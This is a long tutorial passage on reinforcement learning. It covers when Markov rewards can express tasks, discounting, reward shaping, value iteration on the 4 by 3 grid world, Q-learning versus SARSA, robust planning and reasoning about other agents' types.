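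A reward expresses a task defined by a list of acceptable policies if those policies all have the same expected total reward from the start and every other policy has a lower expected total. Abel and colleagues prove that each of the three kinds of task includes some that no Markov reward can express. One example is always moving in the same direction on a grid, where any of the four directions is acceptable.

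A case with two cells is small enough to prove by hand. The agent moves L or R in the first cell, arrives in the second cell either way, and moves L or R again. The designer accepts LL and RR and rejects LR and RL. Let a(L) and a(R) be the rewards for the two moves in the first cell, b(L) and b(R) those in the second, and γ the discount. The values of the four policies are

V(LL) = a(L) + γb(L)

V(RR) = a(R) + γb(R)

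V(LR) = a(L) + γb(R)

V(RL) = a(R) + γb(L)

Adding the first two gives the same total as adding the last two:

V(LL) + V(RR) = V(LR) + V(RL)

If LL and RR were both better than LR and RL, the left side would be larger than the right, so no choice of rewards can produce this ranking. Slips do not change this if the chance of reaching the second cell is the same after either move, because that chance multiplies b in all four lines.

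These preferences violate memorylessness. In the second cell, the designer wants L after L but R after R, although the agent is in the same cell in both cases.

Whether a reward can express a task depends on the test used. Suppose the designer accepts everything except RR. The first test requires LL, LR and RL to have the same value, but by the same equation RR then has that value too, so no reward passes. Abel and colleagues also consider a looser test, which lets acceptable policies differ in value as long as each is better than every unacceptable one. A reward of 1 for L and 0 for R passes this test. The looser test doesn't help with the original task, because the proof didn't depend on LL and RR having equal values.

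In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) treat rewards as a language whose meaning is the preferences they express, so two different reward functions can mean the same thing. They informally summarise the 2021 result as showing that every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that rewards cannot express, but the original theorem shows this only for some environments. If the agent is always in the same cell, for instance, a reward of 1 for each acceptable move and 0 for the others expresses any set.

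A designer who wants only to obtain one particular policy has an easier task. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh observe that a reward can make any chosen deterministic policy optimal, for example by giving 0 for its moves and −1 for all others. The reward still cannot distinguish that policy from one that differs only in cells the agent never reaches. Abel and colleagues count this as another failure of expressivity, whereas Bowling and colleagues rule out preferences between two such policies from the start because the policies produce identical runs.

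### Adding a memory of earlier moves

The two-cell task becomes expressible if the state includes the first move. The second cell then counts as two states, "arrived after L" and "arrived after R". The designer can give a reward of 1 for repeating the first move and 0 for everything else. LL and RR are now worth γ each, while LR and RL are worth 0. The proof no longer applies because the reward for L in the second cell can take two different values.

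On the 4 by 3 board, storing the first direction in the state would require up to five versions of each cell, one for each direction and one for before the first move, so 11 states could become 55. The agent for which later delays are worse needs a clock in the state instead. A reward of 0.90 at the goal, with a penalty of 0.02 for each of the first ten moves and 0.06 for each later move, then gives exactly 0.80, 0.70 and 0.40 for runs of 5, 10 and 15 moves, without a multiplier.

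*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines preferences relative to a suitable set of states, which makes it possible to compare the same plan after a traumatic history and after an elating one.

If the state included the whole history, a reward could represent any utility function over runs, so the practical question is how little memory is enough. Extra memory does not help if the preferences violate one of the first four axioms, as they do when the agent refuses to accept any chance of entering the pit.

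*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways to specify a goal by the rankings of policies each can produce. One is the reward machine, which switches between reward functions depending on what has happened in the run. Another is linear temporal logic, whose formulas, such as "eventually reach the goal and never enter the pit", are true or false of a whole run. Each of these two can express tasks that the other cannot. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive methods is practical to optimise in general.

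### Checking whether a reward exists

Abel and colleagues also give algorithms that find a suitable Markov reward or show that none exists. For a list of acceptable policies, the algorithm first calculates how often each policy is expected to visit each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's value is the sum of these figures, each multiplied by the reward for that state. Requiring one policy to be better than another therefore gives a linear inequality with the rewards as unknowns. Linear programming can find rewards that satisfy a set of these inequalities or show that the inequalities conflict.

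The algorithm only has to compare the acceptable policies with their neighbours, the other policies that differ from an acceptable policy in a single state. Any worse policy can be improved one state at a time until it is optimal, and it must pass through one of these neighbours before it enters the acceptable set. On the 4 by 3 board, each policy has 9 × 3 = 27 neighbours, out of 262,144 policies in total. In the two-cell task, the neighbours of LL and RR are LR and RL, and the resulting inequalities conflict.

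The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem if rewards can take any value. If rewards must come from a fixed, finite set of values, the problem becomes NP-hard, so computer scientists do not expect a fast general method. The designer also has to know the board, because some tasks have a suitable reward on each of several boards but no single reward that works on all of them.

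Abel and colleagues tested how common inexpressible tasks are by generating random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The proportion of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Designers do not choose policies at random, so these proportions are weak evidence of how often a real task would have no suitable reward. Abel and colleagues also warn that the trends may be specific to the environments they used.

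The other experiment used Russell and Norvig's board with a slip probability of 0.35 instead of 0.2. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the pit, choosing sideways moves and relying on slips to make progress. The agent used Q-learning, a method that estimates action values from experience. With a reward produced by the algorithm, it quickly learned one of the two policies exactly. With the usual +1 and −1, its policy stayed slightly different from both on average over 50 runs. The experiment measured similarity to two policies that the usual reward was not meant to favour, so it does not show that this reward is worse for learning in general.

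### What the discount factor means

Most work on grid worlds uses one constant discount γ, so the utility of a run is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a discount of 0.9, a goal worth 1 contributes 0.9⁴ = 0.656 if the agent reaches it on the fifth move and 0.9⁹ = 0.387 on the tenth.

One reading of the discount factor is that the agent is impatient and values the same reward less when it comes later. The discount factor can then determine which goal the agent pursues. Suppose one exit gives a reward of 1 on the third move and another gives 2 on the tenth, with no other rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, the near exit is worth 0.81 and the far one 0.77. At 0.95, they are worth 0.90 and 1.26, so the agent goes to the far exit instead.

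The other reading of the discount is that the run may end after any step, and the agent is not impatient. If the run continues after each step with probability 0.9, the agent has a 0.9⁴ chance of reaching a reward on the fifth move. The expected undiscounted sum of rewards then equals the discounted sum. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh leave discounting out of their definition of a Markov decision process because a chance of termination can replace it. A discount of 0.9 corresponds to an average run of ten steps, and 0.99 to an average of a hundred.

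Both readings lead to the same policy but require different evidence. Impatience is the designer's preference, whereas the chance of a breakdown can be measured and may vary between cells. A designer who includes breakdowns in the transition probabilities and also discounts for them counts them twice.

An advantage of a constant discount is that the agent sticks to its plans. Bowling and colleagues describe a person who prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but after 100 days takes the $100 immediately. A constant discount rules this out, because the agent always prefers the $110 if 110γ is more than 100, where γ is the discount for one day.

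Discounting also keeps the total finite when a run never ends. If the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step for ever, the total is 1/(1 − γ), which is sensitive to γ when γ is close to 1. Pitis notes that raising the discount from 0.990 to 0.991 increases such a total by more than 10 per cent. The right discount also depends on how long a step is. If each move on the board were split into two half-moves, a discount of 0.9 per move would become about 0.949 per half-move.

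### Changing the reward without changing the best policy

A reward can also help an agent learn faster. An agent rewarded only at the goal may wander for a long time before it learns anything, so a designer might add 0.1 for every move that brings it closer. But this can make pacing back and forth better for the agent than finishing. On a board without slips, the agent loses 0.08 and gains 0.10 each time it steps away from the goal and back, for a net gain of 0.02.

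*Potential-based shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999, avoids this problem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following bonus whenever the agent moves from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the discounted bonuses are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

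The potentials in between cancel. If every state that ends a run has potential 0, a finished run gains exactly −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did. If the run never ends, the first term tends to 0 as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Every policy from the same start therefore gains the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

On the 4 by 3 board with no discounting, let the potential of an ordinary cell be −0.1 times the number of moves from there to the goal. The start then has potential −0.5. Each move closer to the goal earns 0.1 and each move further away loses 0.1, so moving back and forth no longer gives a net gain. Every finished run gains 0.5 in total, including those that end in the pit. Stepping into the pit from (3,2) earns a bonus of 0.2. Giving the pit a potential of −0.2 would remove that bonus, but runs that end there would then gain only 0.3. This is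 the same as making the pit 0.2 worse, and it might change the best policy.

Shaping keeps the same best policy because it leaves the ranking of finished runs from the same start unchanged. It can change how the agent ranks two unfinished runs that stop in different cells. This is consistent with the Markov Reward Theorem, which allows only one reward function apart from its scale, because the theorem covers preferences between all finite runs, including unfinished ones.

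Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh describe preferences for which the whole reward is a difference in potential. This happens when only the first and last states of a run matter, as in chess or freestyle swimming but not in gymnastics, where how the athlete performs also counts. On the board, an agent with such preferences would be indifferent between reaching the goal in five moves and in fifty, unless the state included a clock.

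## How the chance of slipping changes the best move

Once every step has a reward, the agent can find the best of the 262,144 policies on the 4 by 3 board by working out how good it is to be in each cell, rather than comparing the policies one by one. The same calculation shows why a modest chance of slipping can make a longer route better than a shorter one.

### The Bellman equation

Write V(s) for the value of cell s under the best policy, meaning the expected sum of rewards from s onwards. By Bellman's principle of optimality, the agent should continue in the best way from wherever its next move takes it. The value of a cell therefore depends on the values of the cells around it:

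V(s) = R(s) + γ × maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

R(s) is the reward for the agent's present cell and γ is the discount factor. The sum averages the values of the cells the agent might reach by taking action a, and maxₐ picks the action with the highest average. This is the *Bellman equation*, and there is one for each ordinary cell.

In (3,3), next to the goal, the best move is Right. The agent reaches the goal with probability 0.8, bumps into the top edge and stays put with probability 0.1, and slips down to (3,2) with probability 0.1. Without discounting, the equation is

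V(3,3) = −0.04 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × V(3,3) + 0.1 × V(3,2)

V(3,3) appears on both sides because the agent may still be there after its move. If the agent knew the best move in every cell, it could find the values by solving nine linear equations in nine unknowns. Because it also has to find the best moves, the equations contain a maximum and are not linear.

The figures below assign rewards to cells, as *Making Complex Decisions* does. The goal's reward is fixed at +1 and the pit's at −1, and rewards are not discounted unless stated. Hahsler's convention, from a different edition of the textbook, would make the value of every ordinary cell 0.04 higher.

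### Value iteration

*Value iteration* starts with a guess for the value of every ordinary cell, usually zero. It puts these guesses into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to get a new value for each cell, then repeats with the new values. One pass over the whole board is called a sweep.

Gao, in *The Value Iteration Algorithm*, traces the first sweeps on this board. In the first, (3,3) becomes

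−0.04 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.76

Every other cell becomes −0.04, because none of them is one move from the goal. In the second sweep, (3,3) becomes

−0.04 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.76 + 0.1 × (−0.04) = 0.832

The table continues the calculation for five cells.

| Sweep | (3,3) | (2,3) | (3,2) | (3,1) | (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.760 | −0.040 | −0.040 | −0.040 | −0.040 |
| 2 | 0.832 | 0.560 | 0.464 | −0.080 | −0.080 |
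| 3 | 0.890 | 0.738 | 0.572 | 0.315 | −0.120 |
| 4 | 0.906 | 0.819 | 0.629 | 0.394 | −0.160 |
| 5 | 0.914 | 0.849 | 0.648 | 0.492 | 0.162 |
| Final | 0.918 | 0.868 | 0.660 | 0.611 | 0.705 |

Each sweep extends the goal's effect to cells one move further away. The start is five moves from the goal, so its value falls by 0.04 in each of the first four sweeps and rises in the fifth.

After k sweeps starting from zero, a cell's value is the most the agent can expect to earn with only k moves left. *Making Complex Decisions* points out that an agent at (3,1) with three moves left has to go Up, since no other route reaches the goal in time, while an agent with a hundred moves left has time to go Left and round the wall. Further sweeps show that Up is the better move until the agent has thirteen or more moves left, when Left becomes better.

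### When the method converges

If the discount factor γ is below 1, value iteration converges from any starting guesses. If two sets of guesses differ by at most d in every cell, averaging over the cells where a move might end cannot make them differ by more than d, and neither can choosing the best action. Discounting then reduces the difference to at most γd. The true values satisfy the Bellman equation, so a sweep leaves them unchanged. Each sweep therefore multiplies the largest error in the guesses by at most γ.

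Louppe, in *Making decisions*, turns this into a number of sweeps. If no reward is larger than Rmax in size, starting from zero gives an error of at most 2Rmax/(1 − γ), so N sweeps are enough to bring the error down to ε when

γᴺ × 2Rmax / (1 − γ) ≤ ε

With Rmax = 1 and a discount of 0.9, an error of at most 0.01 needs 73 sweeps, and an error of at most 0.001 needs only 94. Raising the discount has a larger effect. At 0.99, an error of at most 0.01 needs 986 sweeps.

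The moves are often right long before the values are accurate. *Making Complex Decisions* reports that on the 4 by 3 board with a discount of 0.9, the moves are right after four sweeps, although at least one value is still off by 0.46.

This proof fails without discounting, because a factor of 1 doesn't shrink anything. The method can still converge if the best policy is sure to reach an exit eventually and wandering for ever keeps lowering the total reward, as it does on this board. Hahsler's code needed 58 sweeps before no value changed at all. Each sweep compares four moves in each of nine cells, so the run took 2,088 small calculations.

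*Policy iteration* also finds the same answer. It starts with any policy, solves the linear equations for that policy's values, and then switches each cell to the move that looks best under those values. It stops when no cell changes. Each round produces a better policy and there are finitely many policies, so the process must end.

The values of individual squares also reveal faults that are hard to see from the start square. Hahsler tried a simple policy that goes Up to the top row and then Right. In 1,000 simulated runs from the start square, (1,1), it averaged 0.699, against an expected 0.745 for the best policy under his reward convention. From (4,1), where Up leads into the pit, it averaged −0.867, against 0.428 for the best policy. An agent that starts at (1,1) seldom visits (4,1), so this mistake has little effect on its average.

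### The choice at (3,1)

From (3,1), the goal is three moves away if the agent goes Up past the pit and seven if it goes Left around the wall. Gao uses the final values from value iteration to calculate the expected value of the next cell for each move.

| Move | Intended cell (0.8) | First slip (0.1) | Second slip (0.1) | Action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (2,1): 0.655 | (3,2): 0.660 | stays: 0.611 | **0.6511** |
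| Up | (3,2): 0.660 | (2,1): 0.655 | (4,1): 0.388 | 0.6323 |
| Down | stays: 0.611 | (2,1): 0.655 | (4,1): 0.388 | 0.5931 |
| Right | (4,1): 0.388 | (3,2): 0.660 | stays: 0.611 | 0.4375 |

These figures don't include the reward of −0.04 for (3,1) itself, which is the same for every move. Adding it to 0.6511 gives the cell's value of 0.611.

The cells that Left and Up aim for are worth almost the same. The difference between the two moves comes mainly from the slips, because an agent that tries to go Up may slip into the corner at (4,1), below the pit. The cell (3,2) is also worth less than its distance from the goal would suggest, since an agent there has about a 0.12 chance of ending in the pit.

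The gap is easier to understand as a trade-off between danger and delay. Suppose the agent makes one of the two moves and then follows the best policy.

| First move | Chance of ending in the pit | Expected number of moves |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.026 | 8.4 |
| Up | 0.113 | 4.5 |

Going Left takes 3.9 more moves on average, which lowers expected utility by 0.156. But it also reduces the chance of ending in the pit by 0.0875. Ending at the goal is worth 2 more than ending in the pit, so the lower risk raises expected utility by 0.175. Going Left is therefore better by 0.019, which is less than the penalty for half a move.

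A result this close can change when other parts of the problem change. With a discount of 0.9, for example, the goal is worth much less after a long detour, so the best policy takes the short route past the pit. The expected value of the next cell is then 0.428 for Up and 0.286 for Left.

### How the cost of living changes the policy

Let r be the reward for each ordinary cell, so far −0.04. If a policy is sure to reach an exit, its value from any cell is

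P(goal) − P(pit) + r × (expected number of moves)

For a fixed policy, only r varies in this formula, so the policy's value plots as a straight line against r. The best policy at any r is the one with the highest line, and it changes where another line rises above it. *Making Complex Decisions* shows the best policies for several ranges of r. The table lists the three cells where the risk of the pit matters most.

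| Reward per cell, r | (3,1) | (3,2) | (4,1) | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Right | Right | Up | takes the nearest exit, even the pit |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Up | Up | Left | takes the shortest way to the goal |
| −0.04 | Left | Up | Left | goes round, but accepts some risk |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Left | Left | Down | takes no risk at all |
| Above 0 | any | Left | Down | never leaves |

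When r is below −1.6284, each extra move lowers the agent's total reward by more than it could usually gain from a route with a better chance of success. The pit is four moves from the start and the goal is five, so the agent heads along the bottom row to the pit.

Solving the equations for the crossing points confirms −0.0850 and −0.0221 but changes the other two slightly, to −1.6497 and −0.4526. It also shows that when the reward per step is below −1.6497, the better move from (3,2) is Right, into the pit, rather than Up as in Gao's notes.

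When the reward for each move is between −0.0221 and 0, the agent loses so little by moving that it avoids even the smallest danger. In (3,2) it pushes Left against the inner wall, and in (4,1) it pushes Down against the bottom edge, until a slip moves it somewhere safer. With this policy, the agent takes about 20 moves on average to reach the goal from (4,1).

If r is positive, the agent gains by staying on the board forever. It avoids the goal as well as the pit, so it goes Left in (3,3). In cells where no slip can take it to an exit, every move is equally good. Its undiscounted total reward grows without limit, so value iteration never converges.

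The table skips several ranges, and *Making Complex Decisions* counts six more optimal policies. One change comes at about −0.045, where the best move at (3,1) switches between Left and Up, so the usual −0.04 is close to the point where the short route becomes better.

At r = −0.04, avoiding all risk of the pit lowers the policy's value by about 0.013 per run, or a third of one move's penalty. From the start, the best policy has a 0.014 chance of ending in the pit, takes 6.7 moves on average, and has a value of 0.705. The policy that never risks the pit takes 7.7 moves on average and has a value of 0.693.

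### Changing only the chance of a slip

On the 4 by 3 board, a slip can waste a move, lead to the pit or help the agent. In a simpler example, a slip always lands the agent in the pit. One route to the goal takes three steps past the pit, and the agent slips with probability e at each step. Another route takes seven steps and has no slips. The goal is worth +1, the pit −1 and every step −0.04, including the last.

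The safe route is worth 1 − 7 × 0.04 = 0.72. On the short route, the agent survives all three steps with probability (1 − e)³, and it takes the second and third steps only if it hasn't already fallen. The value of the short route is therefore

2(1 − e)³ − 1 − 0.04 × [1 + (1 − e) + (1 − e)²]

The table also shows the result when the pit is worth −10.

| Chance of falling at each step, e | Short route, pit = −1 | Short route, pit = −10 |
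|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.880 | 0.880 |
| 0.005 | 0.851 | 0.716 |
| 0.01 | 0.822 | 0.554 |
| 0.028 | 0.720 | −0.015 |
| 0.05 | 0.601 | −0.683 |
| 0.1 | 0.350 | −2.089 |

The agent should switch to the safe route when e exceeds about 0.028, or about 0.005 if the pit is worth −10. A rough calculation gives similar thresholds. The safe route's four extra steps reduce the total reward by 4 × 0.04 = 0.16. The short route has about a 3e chance of ending in the pit, which is 2 worse than the goal in the first case and 11 worse in the second. The expected losses are equal when 3e × 2 = 0.16, so e is about 0.027, in the first case, and when 3e × 11 = 0.16, so e is about 0.0048, in the second.

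The best route therefore depends on whether the expected loss from slipping, which is the chance of a slip multiplied by the damage it does, exceeds the utility lost by taking the detour. An agent that ignores slips because they are rare will take the short route at every value of e in the table, even where the expected loss from slipping is more than ten times the loss from the detour.

The same test applies to the 4 by 3 board. With r = −0.04, the agent at (3,1) should go Up if the total chance of a slip is below about 0.175, and Left if it is higher. The actual chance is 0.2, so the agent should go Left.

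### Learning the odds by moving

Value iteration needs the transition probabilities. An agent that doesn't know them can learn action values directly from its moves. *Q-learning*, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps a number Q(s, a) for every action in every state. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward R and arriving in s′, the agent changes that number as follows:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [R + γ × maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

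The part in brackets is the difference between what the move now seems to be worth and the old estimate. The step size α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of this difference that the agent adds to the old estimate.

Suppose the agent is in (3,2), Q for Up is 0.5, and α is 0.1. With rewards attached to moves and no discounting, a slip into the pit lowers the estimate to 0.5 + 0.1 × (−1 − 0.5) = 0.35. If the agent next tries Up from (3,2) and reaches (3,3), where the best action value is 0.9, the estimate rises to 0.35 + 0.1 × (−0.04 + 0.9 − 0.35) = 0.401. Over many visits, each outcome updates the estimate as often as it occurs, so the estimate comes to reflect the chance of a slip even though the agent never calculates that chance.

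To learn, the agent also has to try actions that look worse. A common method is *ε-greedy* selection, in which the agent picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the one with the highest Q. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto state in the *Q-learning* section of their reinforcement learning textbook that the estimates converge to the values of the best policy if the agent keeps updating every state-action pair and the step sizes meet standard conditions.

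*SARSA* differs in one term. Gavin Rummery and Mahesan Niranjan proposed it in 1994, and its name lists what the update uses: state, action, reward, next state, next action. In place of the highest Q in the next state, SARSA uses the Q of the action the agent actually takes there:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [R + γ × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

SARSA's update includes the value of the next action even when that action is random. SARSA therefore estimates how good a move is for an agent that keeps exploring, whereas Q-learning estimates how good it is for an agent that always chooses the best action afterwards.

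### Cliff walking

Sutton and Barto compare the two methods on a grid where every move goes as intended. The start and the goal are at opposite ends of the bottom row, and the cells between them are a cliff. Each move gives a reward of −1, except that a step into the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. There is no discounting, and both methods explore with ε = 0.1.

*Q-learning* reports that the method of that name learns the shortest route, which runs along the edge of the cliff. SARSA learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid. Over 500 training runs, the Q-learning agent receives less reward per run than the SARSA agent because it keeps falling off the edge when it explores.

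Here the slips come from the agent's own exploration. With four actions, an agent at the edge steps Down at random with probability 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.025, for an expected loss of about 2.5 at each cell. The grid is usually twelve columns wide, with ten cells next to the cliff, so an agent that passes all ten falls with probability about 1 − 0.975¹⁰ = 0.22. Walking along the top row of the four-row grid instead takes only four extra moves.

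SARSA and Q-learning differ only in how they treat falls caused by the agent's own policy, which SARSA includes in its estimates and Q-learning leaves out. If a gust of wind caused the falls instead, both methods would learn to keep away from the edge, because the wind would be part of the transition probabilities.

The better route depends on whether the agent will stop exploring. If it trains in a simulator and then acts without exploring, falls during training do no harm, so it should learn the shortest route. If it learns on a real robot, or will go on exploring after training, it should avoid walking along the edge. *Q-learning* adds that both methods would eventually learn the shortest route if ε were gradually reduced. A later section covers what happens when a person's interruptions, rather than random exploration, change what the agent does as it learns.

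Q-learning can also overrate a risky option because its update uses the highest of several noisy estimates, which tends to be too high. In an example from Sutton and Barto, going right from state A ends the run with a reward of 0, while going left leads to state B, which has many actions that each give a random reward averaging −0.1. Left is worse on average, but some action at B usually looks good after a few lucky draws. Across 10,000 simulated learners, Q-learning at first went left far more often than right, and even late in training it went left about 5 percentage points more often than exploration alone would explain.

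*Double Q-learning* largely removes this bias by keeping two sets of estimates, each learned from different moves. It uses one set to choose the best action and the other to estimate its value, so lucky outcomes that raise an estimate in the first set don't raise the one in the second.

### The cost of a wrong estimate

An agent that plans perfectly can still choose the wrong move if its estimate of the slip chance is wrong. On the 4 by 3 board the loss is often small, because the best and second-best moves are almost equally good near the slip chance at which they swap places. For example, an agent that believes the total chance of a slip is 0.1 when it is actually 0.2 will go Up at (3,1) and lose about 0.02 in expected utility compared with going Left.

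In the example with two routes, a large underestimate of e can lose more expected utility than a large overestimate. When the pit is worth −1, an agent that overestimates e and takes the safe route loses at most 0.88 − 0.72 = 0.16. An agent that underestimates e and takes the other route loses 0.37 if the true chance of slipping is 0.1, and 0.79 if it is 0.2. With the pit at −10, it loses 2.81 when the true chance is 0.1.

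Rare slips are also hard to measure. If e were exactly 0.028, the agent would still have a 5 per cent chance of taking 106 steps past the pit without falling, so it would need about that many steps without a fall to be reasonably confident that the short route was better. With the pit at −10, it would need about 600, and it would risk falling on each one.

An agent that underestimates the danger of the short route takes it and eventually falls into the pit, which raises its estimate. If it overestimates the danger, it takes the safe route, where it learns nothing about the pit, so its mistake can last indefinitely unless it explores.

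If the agent can assign probabilities to the possible values of e, it can choose the move with the highest expected utility. Suppose it is 90 per cent sure that e is 0 and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that e is 0.1. The short route is then worth 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.827, which is higher than 0.72.

### Planning for the worst case

*Robust planning* uses a range of possible transition probabilities instead of a single estimate, and chooses the policy that does best if the worst of them is true. The Bellman equation gains a minimum:

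V(s) = R(s) + γ × maxₐ min_P Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

The minimum covers all the transition probabilities the designer considers possible for that state and action. Value iteration still converges when γ is below 1. Taking the minimum over the same options cannot widen the largest gap between two sets of value estimates, so each sweep shrinks that gap to at most γ times its previous size.

The agent that was 90 per cent sure of having no slips now takes the safe route, because the short one is worth only 0.35 in the worst case. Its choice now depends only on the highest value of e in the range, however unlikely the agent thinks that value is. It takes the short route if that value is below 0.028 and the safe route if it is above.

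This protects the agent from the worst errors. It can count on 0.72 whatever e turns out to be, but it gives up 0.16 per run if there are no slips. That may be reasonable when the pit is worth −10 and nobody knows how likely a fall is, but it is a poor choice when the designer has included an unlikely value of e just to be careful, because that one extreme value then determines the route.

On a larger board, the equation can be more pessimistic than the designer intended, because it uses the worst probabilities for each state and action separately. Suppose the designer knows only that the total chance of a slip on the 4 by 3 board is between 0.1 and 0.3. For an agent that goes Up from (3,2), the worst case is 0.3, because a slip can take it into the pit. For an agent that pushes Left against the wall there, the worst case is 0.1, because it needs a slip to get away and would wait ten moves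 for one on average. The robust agent therefore compares the two moves by assuming a slip chance of 0.3 for the first and 0.1 for the second, although the real chance is the same for both.

A designer can require the chance of a slip to be the same in every cell and look for the policy with the best worst case. The worst slip chance then depends on what the policy does across the whole board, so the agent can no longer work out the best move one cell at a time.

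## Other agents whose behaviour can be predicted

If a second robot on the board follows a fixed policy, the agent can treat the robot's moves as one more source of chance, like slips.

### Averaging over the other agent's moves

In a Markov game, the next state depends on what both agents do. Write P(s′ | s, a, c) for the chance of arriving in s′ when the agent takes action a and the other agent takes action c, and π(c | s) for the chance that the other agent takes c in state s. An agent that knows π can average over c:

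P′(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(c | s) × P(s′ | s, a, c)

If the rewards also depend on c, the agent averages them in the same way. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process, which value iteration can solve. The resulting policy is the agent's *best response*, the one with the highest expected utility given what the other agent does.

Suppose the agent is at (2,3) on the 4 by 3 board and a second robot is at (3,3), between the agent and the goal. At each step the robot stays with probability 0.7 and moves down to (3,2) with probability 0.3. The agent chooses Right, which moves it to (3,3) with probability 0.8 if that square is empty. If the agent slips, it hits the top edge or the inner wall and stays where it is.

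| Next state | Probability |
|---|---|
| Agent at (2,3), robot at (3,3) | 0.7 |
| Agent at (3,3), robot at (3,2) | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 |
| Agent at (2,3), robot at (3,2) | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 |

The agent doesn't need to know π if it can learn from experience. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) points out that single-agent learning methods are enough as long as the other agents are not learning themselves. Q-learning's value estimates, for example, would come to reflect how often the robot blocks the way, just as they reflect the chance of a slip.

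If the state included the agent's cell but not the robot's, the chance of moving from (2,3) to (3,3) would depend on the past. After one failed attempt, for instance, the robot is still in the way with probability 0.7/0.76, or about 0.92. The state also has to include the robot's memory. A robot that patrols back and forth along the top row may be heading left or right when it is in (2,3), so the state needs its direction as well as its cell.

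### Two corridors and a guard

Suppose two corridors lead to a goal with a reward of +1, and each step has a reward of −0.04. The short corridor takes 3 steps and the long one 7. A guard stands in one of them and does not move during the trip. Getting past the guard lengthens the trip to 9 steps in the short corridor or 11 in the long one. The agent can't see the guard before choosing, but it knows the probability b that the guard is in the short corridor.

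The short corridor takes 3 + 6b steps on average. The long one takes 7 + 4(1 − b) = 11 − 4b, because the guard is there whenever it isn't in the short one. The short corridor is better when

3 + 6b < 11 − 4b

which means when b is below 0.8. At b = 0.5, the short corridor takes 6 steps on average and the long one 9, for expected utilities of 0.76 and 0.64.

The agent should therefore take the short corridor even when it will probably meet the guard there. If the guard is in the short corridor, choosing it wastes only 2 steps, because the long way round would have taken 7. If the guard is in the long corridor, choosing that one wastes 8. The detour is worthwhile only if the guard is more than four times as likely to be in the short corridor as in the long one.

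### Two kinds of guard

The agent may not know the guard's policy. Suppose the guard is equally likely to be one of two types. One type stands in the short corridor on 90 per cent of trips and the other on 10 per cent, and both types choose their place independently for each trip. On the first trip, b is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the agent takes the short corridor.

Say it meets the guard there. A guard of the first type would be there with probability 0.9 and a guard of the second type with probability 0.1. Bayes' rule multiplies each type's earlier probability by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

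P(first type | sighting) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

For the next trip, b is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The short corridor now takes 7.92 steps on average and the long one 7.72, so a single sighting changes the agent's route. If the short corridor had been clear, b would have fallen to 0.18.

The agent learns where the guard was whichever corridor it takes, because a clear corridor means the guard was in the other one. Each observation that the guard was in the short corridor multiplies the odds in favour of the first type by 9, and each observation that it was in the long corridor divides them by 9. One observation of each kind leaves the odds unchanged.

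*A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (2015) combines such beliefs with the Bellman equation, so that an agent can plan several moves ahead among others it has never met. *E-HBA* (2019) gives the full calculation. The agent averages the payoff of each of its own actions over the other agent's possible types, weighted by its belief in each type, and over the actions each type might take.

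### Looking before choosing

If the agent could see where the guard was before setting off, it would take the long corridor (7 steps) when the guard was in the short one and the short corridor (3 steps) otherwise. The trip would then take 3 + 4b steps on average.

| b | Best choice without looking | Steps without looking | Steps after looking | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | short | 3.60 | 3.40 | 0.20 |
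| 0.5 | short | 6.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | either | 7.80 | 6.20 | 1.60 |
| 0.82 | long | 7.72 | 6.28 | 1.44 |
| 1 | long | 7.00 | 7.00 | 0 |

If looking takes one step, it is worthwhile when b is between 0.5 and 0.875. Looking saves the most steps when b is 0.8, where the agent has no reason to prefer either corridor. After the first sighting, the agent knows more about the guard, but looking is more valuable (1.44 steps instead of 1) because b is now close to 0.8.

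Learning the guard's type helps the agent less than seeing where the guard is. An agent that knew the type would take the long corridor against the first type (7.4 steps) and the short one against the second (3.6 steps), for an average of 5.5. That saves only half a step compared with always taking the short corridor, although it does so on every trip.

Some ways of finding out about another agent change what it does, unlike looking at the guard. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) gives an example in which two players choose ten times whether to cooperate or defect. In each round, a player scores −1 if both cooperate, −3 if both defect, 0 for defecting against a cooperator and −5 for cooperating with a defector. The second player is equally likely to be "Coop", which always cooperates, or "Grim", which cooperates until the first player defects and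 then defects in every later round.

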